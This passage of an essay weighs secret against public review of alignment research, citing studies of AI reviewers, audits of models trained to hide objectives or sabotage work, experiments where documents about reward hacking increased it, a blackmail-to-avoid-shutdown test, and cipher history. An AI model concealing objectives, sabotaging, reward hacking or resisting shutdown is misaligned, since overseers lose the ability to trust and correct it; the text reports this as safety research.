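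The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had reported only the results that suited them, but no system flagged this. The most likely flaw in the honesty method is also an omission. The researcher's paper could have every number right and still lack any test of matters the checker can't verify.

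In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in thirty papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed sign in a minor term to the reversal of a cited conclusion. The best of twelve AI systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, the field closest to most alignment work.

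The instructions affected error detection almost as much as the choice of model did. When Zubeldia and colleagues requested a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the machine-learning errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 51%. With the short prompt, Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, just read each astrophysics paper and replied. Detailed instructions led it to write 21 programs to check calculations, and its detection rate rose from 29% to 61%. An author can therefore raise d by telling reviewers exactly what to check, although she can only list checks she has thought of.

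Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. For the leading systems taken together, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Answering a mistaken objection to an alignment theorem could take an author weeks. The test covered individual equations, not complete proofs. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but not whether the theorem's conditions are realistic.

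The results are less encouraging for errors that invalidate a paper's main claim. *FLAWS* (2025) tested AI systems on 713 such errors, which a language model had inserted into published papers. The best system, GPT-5, identified 39% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. GPT-5 is older than the models in the other two studies, so its lower score may reflect the model more than the kind of error. All of these models now have stronger successors. Because there is often no agreed answer to score against, Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubtful interpretations, which are the faults that reviewers of an alignment proposal most need to find.

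AI reviewers are still a considerable help to an author who wants secrecy. For the price of a few cups of coffee, she can consult several quite different reviewers without telling any colleague about her idea. But the companies that run the models would receive her text, and if her discovery is about faster training, she may want to keep it from them more than from anyone else.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

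A paper may correctly describe a method that produces a model with an unnoticed fault. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a fault. It trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting mistakes in the programs that grade answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the model's fault. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill, but the result fits the idea that some faults are hard to find without such access.

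If so, publishing a paper is a weak form of public review. Readers of the researcher's paper would have less access than the losing team, since they would not even have her model. She would have to release the model and its training data to let outsiders work as the winning teams did.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with similar tools. According to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded 13% of the time, often because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If agents succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time. But someone has to recognise which answer is right, and an author with dozens of public objections would face the same problem. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training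 data were key to the agent's success. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agent, so the result may overstate its ability.

Access to a model's internals did not always help. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals improved on conversation for some of the easier targets, but for the harder ones they often made no difference or made the results worse. The investigator sometimes failed to use a tool, or had useful evidence and drew no conclusion from it.

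The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted a behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The detection rate for planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for faults that arise by accident.

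In a third experiment, a small closed review did very well. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per model, and one human auditor used them to sort all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out when it condensed thousands of conversations into averages and a report.

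The auditor normally does this job at Anthropic and knew what kind of fault to expect. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The experiment shows that a single expert with good access can find an obvious fault, but it gives little indication of how well such an audit would work on a model that conceals its aims.

### The formula with measured detection rates

The table keeps the earlier assumption that the honesty method has a 90% chance of being flawed, but uses measured detection rates instead of the assumed 10%.

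| Reviewers, none of whom reports the flaw | Detection rate | Probability that the method is still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 10% each, as assumed earlier | 87% |
| 3 people | 25% each, as in the 1998 trial | 79% |
| 10 people | 25% each | 34% |
| 30 people | 25% each | 0.2% |
| 1 AI system | 71%, the best in Litvak's test | 72% |
| 11 AI systems, if they miss errors independently | 30% to 71% each | 0.1% |
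| The same AI systems, with their actual overlap | 93% together | 39% |

At 25% per reviewer, the researcher would need 18 reports to bring the probability below 5%, compared with 49 at the assumed rate. If only 53% of those she asked replied, as in the 1998 trial, she would have to ask about 34 people.

The last two rows show a measured example of a shared blind spot. If Litvak's eleven reviewers had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have got past all of them. In fact, all eleven systems missed 7% of the errors. That is far below the 30% assumed in the earlier illustration, but it still raises the probability that a method nobody faulted is flawed from 0.1% to 39%. Running the same systems more times would not lower that probability.

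Better detection also improves closed review, so it does not necessarily favour publication. With the invented values used earlier for harms and benefits, publishing was better if it brought faster training forward by less than about six months. If each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding the flaw, three trusted colleagues would find it 58% of the time, and that limit falls to about four months. If a private panel of AI systems could find it 93% of the time, the limit would fall to just over one month. But the 93% assumes that a conceptual mistake is as easy to find as a planted error in a psychology paper, and it is probably much harder.

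The formula is also hard to apply when reviewers always object to something. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers. 71 errors accounted for only some of them, and nobody checked how many of the rest were correct. The formula describes what happens when reviewers raise no objections, which an author who receives fifty per paper never sees. She has to judge the objections herself, and her blind spots may lead her to dismiss the one that matters.

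In all the journal trials, as in closed review, an editor chooses a few people and asks each for a confidential report on the whole manuscript. Anyone can choose to read a published proposal, and most readers will read only the summary. But a few may have worked for years on the assumption that fails, or may be annoyed enough to spend a month on a refutation. The trials measure how well the average assigned reviewer does, whereas public review depends heavily on whether the best-placed reader sees the work and has a reason to respond.

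None of these experiments directly compared public review with review by small panels. An experiment could randomly assign flawed proposals to one or the other, but it would be hard to justify misleading a whole field for the comparison. Even then, the experimenters could plant only mistakes they already understood. The newest conceptual work may contain mistakes that nobody in the field recognises yet, so measured detection rates are likely to be too high for that work.

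### How writing about AI affects later models

Anthropic trained the model in its 2025 game partly on invented documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues used documents to train half of their models. A model can evidently learn a behaviour from text that describes it. Companies train models on text from the public internet, so people who write openly about dangerous AI might help to produce it.

The LessWrong post *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* describes public alignment research as an "adversarial manual" for misaligned systems. This worry combines two possibilities, that descriptions of misbehaviour might make a model more inclined to misbehave and that they might give useful information to a model that already is. Experiments so far have mostly tested the first.

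In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. They had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. The researchers continued training several Anthropic models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that offered some incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone.

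In the largest model, the documents about cheating raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about good behaviour lowered it to 3.5%. The documents about cheating also raised the rate of reasoning openly aimed at reward from 0.5% to 7.3%. The documents about good behaviour raised that rate too, to 2.2%, perhaps because some of them presented honest work as the best way to earn reward. One of the smaller models did not cheat more after training on the documents about cheating, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

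They then put a separate model, Claude Haiku, through several kinds of training like those a company uses before release. The most serious effects almost disappeared. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, which had already been very rare, fell to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one method, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5%, compared with 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be noise.

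But suppressing a tendency may not remove it. In a further test, Hu and colleagues trained models on helpful conversations until the models reasoned very little about reward, then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. Models that had earlier been trained on text about cheating started reasoning about reward much more often than the others.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports how such text affects models when it is included from the start of training. It compares four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models were tested on 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted to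 keep its power or avoid being shut down.

The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time in situations like those in the invented documents. Training on documents about bad behaviour raised this rate to 51%, while filtering lowered it to 31% and training on documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On topics the documents had not covered, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 40% of the time. Training on documents about bad behaviour did not change this rate, but filtering lowered it to 22% and training on documents about good behaviour lowered it to 6%.

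All four models then had the same further training to turn them from text predictors into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model that has learned clearly what bad conduct is can more easily be trained away from it. When the researchers instead added documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, some of the damage lasted through the further training.

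Anthropic has since deliberately trained models on documents about good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations, including one where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the advantage of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reinforces the responses that score well on practice tasks.

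Kutasov and colleagues had an even better result from training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. About three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the test scores as much as 85 million tokens of situations modelled on the tests, and they generalised better to other tests. Training on situations similar to the tests could hide the problem, since it improved the test scores without a matching improvement elsewhere.

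| Experiment and measure | No added documents | About bad behaviour | About good behaviour | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: reward hacking in the largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% | In a separate model, small effects remained and the most serious almost vanished |
| *Alignment Pretraining*: harmful choices | 45% | 51% | 9% | 34% with no added documents, 9% with documents about good behaviour |
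| Kutasov and colleagues: blackmail | 65% | Not tested | 19% | In a related experiment, the advantage of documents lasted |

The evidence doesn't yet show that good examples have a larger effect than bad ones. They did in *Alignment Pretraining*, but in Hu and colleagues' largest model the text about bad behaviour had the larger effect. A rate of 4.7% leaves little room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference. The tests also measured different things, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do over weeks of work.

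All three experiments used text that a language model had written for the purpose. Slight evidence suggests that real publications can also influence models. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic researchers who saw signs in some tests that earlier alignment papers had influenced their model. The researchers also suspected that their model had learned from its training text to associate reward hacking with broader misalignment, so that learning to cheat made it behave worse in other ways. Adding one line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the bad behavior from spreading. If this explanation is right, developers can sometimes deal with a harmful association without removing the text that created it.

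### Keeping threat models off the public internet

One response to Hu and colleagues' results is to stop describing new threat models, or accounts of how a system might cause harm, in public. Anyone who developed one would instead send it privately to the few organisations that could act on it.

The amount of text used in the experiments is a reason not to apply this to everything. Most of the change in Hu and colleagues' models came within the first 59 million tokens, roughly the length of 15,000 forum posts of 3,000 words. Some change appeared by the first measurement, after about 15 million tokens, so less text may be enough. But those documents all made the same few claims and came together at the end of pretraining, whereas a real post is mixed in with hundreds of billions of other tokens or more. One author is unlikely to change a model's inclinations much, though thousands of people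 repeating the same prediction might.

Secrecy would also keep independent researchers from learning which threats the leading companies take most seriously, so nobody outside could point out that a supposed threat was impossible or that a worse one had been overlooked. Some people therefore favour withholding only those threat models that are new, hard to think of, or exceptionally terrible. The experiments don't refute this narrower rule, but they provide little direct support for it because they used familiar kinds of misbehaviour. A more relevant experiment would be to invent an obscure kind of misbehaviour, describe it in a handful of training documents, and test whether a model took it up.

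Filtering training data could protect models while leaving people free to read and criticise safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering clearly helped, but the filter removed about 9% of all pretraining documents, including much general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing safety research. Once the researchers added documents about good behaviour, filtering made little further difference.

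Filtering also depends on every developer choosing to do it, and it doesn't stop a model from finding the same material by searching the web while it works. Forums could show sensitive posts only to logged-in members, which would keep out simple web scrapers but not a determined company or an agent with an account.

Keeping safety writing from models also has drawbacks. The helpful documents in *Alignment Pretraining* often showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, so they described the threat along with the right response. Models also help make other models safe. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess newly trained models. A model that had never read about deception or reward hacking would probably be worse at spotting them.

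The case for secrecy is stronger for information about particular tests and monitors, because a model might need to read it only once. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching, and that filtering out such accounts may be worthwhile. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so that they could not have read about it. Litvak accepted that publishing the planted errors would spoil them as a test, but published them anyway because new ones are easy to make by the same method. The researcher could similarly publish her test method and examples of honest answers, but keep the questions she uses to judge new models private.

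## The record of secret and public ciphers

A cipher is a method for scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key, usually a short secret string, can read them. The experiments on reviewers used mistakes that the experimenters already understood, whereas some mistakes in real ciphers went unnoticed for more than ten years. Some cipher designers worked in secret and others in the open, so the history of ciphers allows a rough comparison of secret and public review.

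### Why cryptographers distrust their own designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. The third requirement, that users must be able to change the key at will, helps explain why. An army can replace a lost key the same day, whereas losing a secret method would force it to replace its equipment. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the third requirement, although the second is famous.

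Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that the principle only requires designers to treat the method as public while they create it. They don't have to publish it, so an intelligence agency can follow the principle and still classify every cipher it makes. Kerckhoffs did want people to publish attacks on ciphers. He showed how to break ciphers that senior officers had recommended, denied that this made him "a bad citizen", and blamed the poor state of military ciphers on officers who had never learned how earlier ones failed.

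The usual argument for outside review comes from a remark by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." *Schneier's Law* traces the idea back at least to Charles Babbage, who complained in 1864 that everyone with a slight knowledge of deciphering thought he could construct an unbreakable cipher. Schneier's own complaint is that designers who fail to break their own ciphers offer that failure as evidence that the ciphers are secure. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a scheme as a student that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

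A short review by an expert helps, but less than one might hope. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes an untrained client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day and the repaired version in two days. Schneier worries more about weak ciphers that survive a first look, because usually nobody looks at them again. Some reach the market. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) gives the example of a protocol for electricity networks with a home-made method of authenticating messages. Researchers recovered its secret key with 13 queries, and a more elaborate attack needed only four.

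Nobody has proved that a practical cipher of this kind is secure. The best available evidence is that capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, so cryptographers came to trust designs with a long public record of failed attacks. Schneier adds that a single flaw can ruin a whole system, which is why sensible designers build new systems mostly from parts that others have already tried to break.

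### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not see, and the government invited five outside experts to examine it and publish their opinion.

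Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found "no significant risk" that anyone could break Skipjack by a method faster than trying every key. They met for three days in June and three in July, and worked individually in between. They admitted that a full evaluation would take many years of labour, so they mainly examined how NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own. In NSA's testing, dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. NSA had included less experienced evaluators because they were not attached to past approaches, so in the terms of the reviewer formula, it had tried to reduce its shared blind spots without letting anyone outside see the design.

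The panel left the rest of the Clipper system for a later report, and an outsider found a flaw in that part. Before a conversation, each chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation, and a 16-bit checksum (a number computed from other data to detect errors). Police could use the field to recover the key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it could test only the checksum, so a random field would pass about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. A user could try random fields on a chip until one passed, then send it. Skipjack would still fully protect the conversation, but the police could not recover the key from the field.

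Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, discovered this. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls writing it up in April 1994, a year after the government's announcement. He had never seen the classified design. NSA had given him a card containing a similar chip and, to his surprise, had agreed to let him publish whatever he found. Like the losing team in Anthropic's game, he could only test the system from outside. But a chip gives the same answer every time, and Blaze learned how the checksum worked from a few careful experiments.

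The government did not accept that this was a mistake. In June 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards for encryption, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the attack did not weaken users' privacy. It said the system's designers had known that a determined user could defeat police access and had accepted this as a trade-off. NIST also quoted Blaze's own draft, which conceded that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a telephone call. If NIST was right about the designers, closed review had found the problem before Blaze did, but nobody had told the public.

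NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. By the next day, after several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, had an attack on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. A round is one pass of the scrambling operation, and cryptographers attack shortened versions to see how much margin of safety the full cipher has. The following year, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1999) removed three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which combine bits, and could then break the modified cipher in seconds on a personal computer. They concluded that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) presented an attack on all but one of the rounds.

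None of these attacks breaks all 32 rounds, so they did not overturn the panel's main conclusion. Its account of NSA's process held up less well. The panel had written that NSA removed even harmless properties if they might hint at a weakness, but Knudsen, Robshaw and Wagner argued from the structure of the published cipher that some of these properties remained. The closed review seems to have judged correctly whether Skipjack was breakable, but to have given too favourable an impression of how close it came to being broken.

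### TETRA police radios

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies around the world use a radio standard called TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s and published most of it, but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels describe how they extracted the algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio after more than two decades of secrecy.

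One of the algorithms, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key, which would give about 10²⁴ possibilities, but it reduced the key to 32 bits, leaving about four billion. According to Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the researchers could find the key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, told Zetter that export rules had required the reduction. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* calls it debatable whether "backdoor" is the right word, though the design did hide the key's true length.

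TEA1 is therefore a poor example of closed reviewers missing a mistake. Crypto Museum reports that other members of ETSI's expert group had evaluated the algorithm, and that one developer said the reduction was in the specification and easy to see in the code. Some outsiders may also have known, since Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described exported TETRA encryption as "less than 40-bits". Customers, including pipeline and railway operators, did not know about the reduction when they had to decide whether the radios were safe enough for them.

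Another flaw is better evidence about review, because ETSI had not known of it. An attacker with a fake base station could decrypt messages and perhaps send false ones, whichever algorithm the radios used. Meijer and colleagues point out that this flaw was in the public protocol, so anyone could have found it without seeing the secret algorithms. They speculate that the secrecy discouraged researchers from looking. Similarly, if the researcher with the honesty method published her results but kept the training recipe secret, her readers might not bother to examine even the parts they could see.

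Secrecy also made reassurances hard to believe. Meijer and colleagues had noticed an odd component in another algorithm, TEA3. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him it was not a weakness but gave no details. Zetter objected that a government might say that whether or not it was true. She then asked Gregor Leander, a professor of cryptography in Germany, who thought the component was very poorly designed but could not see a way to exploit it. This was much the same as the government's answer, but Leander had no obvious reason to hide a weakness.

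Murgatroyd told Zetter that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". A few months later, in November 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that his committee had agreed unanimously to publish all the algorithms, including new ones it had at first meant to keep secret. ETSI said that public scrutiny allows people to find flaws before an algorithm is widely used. Other TETRA encryption stayed secret. Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) reports that the same researchers extracted an additional layer of encryption from another manufacturer's radio and found that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* lists this among six further flaws. One small team found nearly everything the public knows about TETRA's weaknesses, which is a little worrying.

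### Where secret work was ahead

The best cryptographers working in secret have sometimes known much more than the public. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), until the 1970s the most advanced American methods were classified and used mostly for military, diplomatic and intelligence purposes. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began to change this. IBM designed it around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM would not explain some of the design choices.

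The reason came out much later. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's team, to which he belonged, had known by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses two messages, a and b, with a known difference between them, and has both encrypted. The difference is their XOR, written ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever the two strings of bits disagree. Inside the cipher, each message combines with the secret key k, but the key cancels out of the difference:

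(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference partway into the cipher without knowing the key. DES then sends the data through small lookup tables. If a table turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict the next step too, and after enough correct predictions can work out the key. IBM chose tables in which no such prediction would hold more than a quarter of the time. It also arranged the cipher so that any pattern of differences must pass through many tables. If the pattern passes through n tables that behave independently, the whole prediction holds with probability at most (1/4)ⁿ.

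After talks with NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret because the attack worked on many other ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage. Outside researchers began to work it out in the late 1980s, and the first full publication came in 1990, sixteen years after IBM knew of it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, showed how to break DES in a few minutes when it was reduced to eight of its 16 rounds. Because DES had been secretly strengthened against the attack, breaking the full cipher took about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

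Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret harmed other cipher designers, who could not guard against an attack they had never heard of. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, was one of the first to be broken with it. Withholding an attack protects the people who already know about it, but others will repeat the mistake that it exploits. Similarly, an alignment researcher who discovers a general way for honesty training to fail, and keeps it private because it came out of capabilities work, would leave other developers in NTT's position.

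The silence also made DES look worse than it was. The National Bureau of Standards recorded that participants at workshops on the standard questioned whether a public standard should rest on classified criteria. Many people suspected NSA of planting a weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that NSA had not tampered with the design, but had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. The secret experts were right about the hidden part of the design, but outside critics were more far-sighted about the key length, which was public. One scientist at the first workshop argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

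GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, also had a lead in public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in 1997. Its lead had lasted about four to six years, compared with sixteen for differential cryptanalysis, a range wide enough to make it hard to estimate how long a lead secrecy will give.

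Closed review has also caught a flaw in GCHQ's own work. In 2007 its information security branch designed Soliloquy, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. By 2013, before anyone relied on the scheme, the agency's researchers had found a way for a quantum computer to break it. They abandoned it and described the failure publicly in 2014. Academic cryptographers then proved a step that the agency had only sketched, and showed that some published schemes with a similar structure were also at risk. Publishing the failure therefore helped people who had made a related mistake.

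Cases like this are hard to count. The public knows about Soliloquy because GCHQ chose to talk about it. An agency has less reason to talk about a secret cipher that failed in use, and no reason to announce that one is still working. Public ciphers have a fairly complete record of success and failure, but the public learns about secret ones only when their owners declassify information or outsiders extract it from a radio, so nobody can use these cases to calculate a failure rate for closed review.

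### Public competitions and late breaks

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES. Fifteen teams entered designs for what became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Every team published its design and had a strong reason to break the others. Landau writes that during the first public meeting about the candidates, rival cryptographers found a weakness in the way Magenta, the German telephone company's entry, fed the key into the cipher. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it has been the standard since 2001.

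A lack of objections to a cipher may only mean that few people have examined it. The AES competition largely avoided this problem because entrants had a strong motive to examine rival designs, since they could make a name for themselves by breaking one.

Even so, public review can be slow. In 2016 NIST asked for public-key systems that would withstand quantum computers. Rainbow, a signature scheme public since 2005, became a finalist. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that could recover a key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a key-exchange scheme whose underlying method dated from 2011. Their attack on its smallest version took about an hour.

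Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem was older than SIKE, but for eleven years nobody who knew it well had connected it with the scheme. This is an example of the shared blind spot in the reviewer formula, and more reviewers of the usual kind would probably not have helped. Publication did help, because it allowed someone with different knowledge to eventually come across the scheme, but nobody could have predicted how long that would take.

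NIST had not yet made either scheme a standard, so in this sense the process worked. Both schemes relied on mathematical problems that fewer people had studied than the older problems behind most encryption in use. A new alignment method is more like SIKE than like AES, because few people specialize in alignment and they started recently. Five or ten years without a known flaw would therefore be weaker evidence for the method than for an ordinary cipher.

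### Attacks found by AI

A weakness in HAWK, a candidate in another NIST competition, came to light in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient confirm who sent a message. It had reached the third round after two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack is still too slow to threaten the larger versions of HAWK, but it halves the effective strength of a key. Doubling the key size to compensate would remove much of the reason for using HAWK.

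HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would lead to an attack, but had not settled whether HAWK's grid had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, supervised by a person who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together, and the first to examine the key idea rejected it as infeasible before a second made it work. Published work had already identified where to look, but no one had searched there persistently enough.

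A long record of public review can keep people from examining a cipher, much as secrecy did with TETRA, if everyone assumes that others have already looked. Anthropic's other main result is an example. When the company asked Claude to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES, the model at first made little effort, reasoning that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and there was nothing easy to find. It searched for new ideas only after repeated instructions. Within about a week it had an attack on seven of the ten rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

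Some of these attacks are much easier to check than others. A model can produce a convincing argument that is wrong, so an attack that someone can run from start to finish is much easier to trust than one that is only described in writing.

| Target | What the attack needs | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme | About 2³⁸ operations, where experts had expected 2⁶⁴ | Run the code and see whether it recovers the key |
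| LEA, a cipher for small devices, cut from 24 rounds to 13 | Fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and under an hour on a desktop computer | Pick a random key and see whether the attack finds it |
| AES cut from ten rounds to seven | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect | Follow the argument, which took two researchers nearly a month |

Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck as models produce more such results. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. This was an easy case because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic asked what researchers should do about flaws in systems already in use. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to weaknesses they had found.

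Objections to alignment proposals also vary in how easily other people can check them. If a critic shows that the honesty method's model misreports a calculation whose steps are on record, anyone with the model can repeat the test. If the critic argues that the model's honesty won't carry over to matters the checker can't verify, other people have to follow the reasoning, and they may still disagree after a month. The most important objections are likely to be of the second kind.

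### How far the comparison with alignment holds

Cryptographers have an unusually clear definition of failure. A cipher is broken, at least in theory, if someone can recover the key or read messages faster than by trying every key. Attacks on a shortened cipher, which has fewer rounds and is therefore weaker, are also informative because the gap between the attacked version and the full one gives a rough safety margin. The researcher has no comparable definition of failure. A single lie from her model does not show that the method has failed, since all models sometimes make false statements, and she has not said how many would be too many. She also can't use small models the way cryptographers use shortened ciphers. A design that resists attack with fewer rounds should be at least as hard to break with all of them, but an alignment method that works on a small model may still fail on a larger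 one, which is the harder case.

The Clipper dispute shows that even cryptographers need to agree on what a system is for before they can agree on whether it has failed. Blaze's discovery gave a police officer reason to object, but not a user who wanted privacy. People who disagree about what counts as an honest account, or about whom an AI system should obey, could likewise disagree about whether an alignment proposal had failed.

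Ciphers are also easier to test. A student with a laptop can attack a published design and often confirm within hours that an attack works. Testing the honesty method requires the recipe and far more computing power. The researcher might follow HAWK's designers, who supplied a deliberately weak version for people to attack. She could release one small trained model and invite outsiders to make it lie about its reasoning, while keeping the recipe secret. That would test the small model's behavior, but not how well the method works on larger models.

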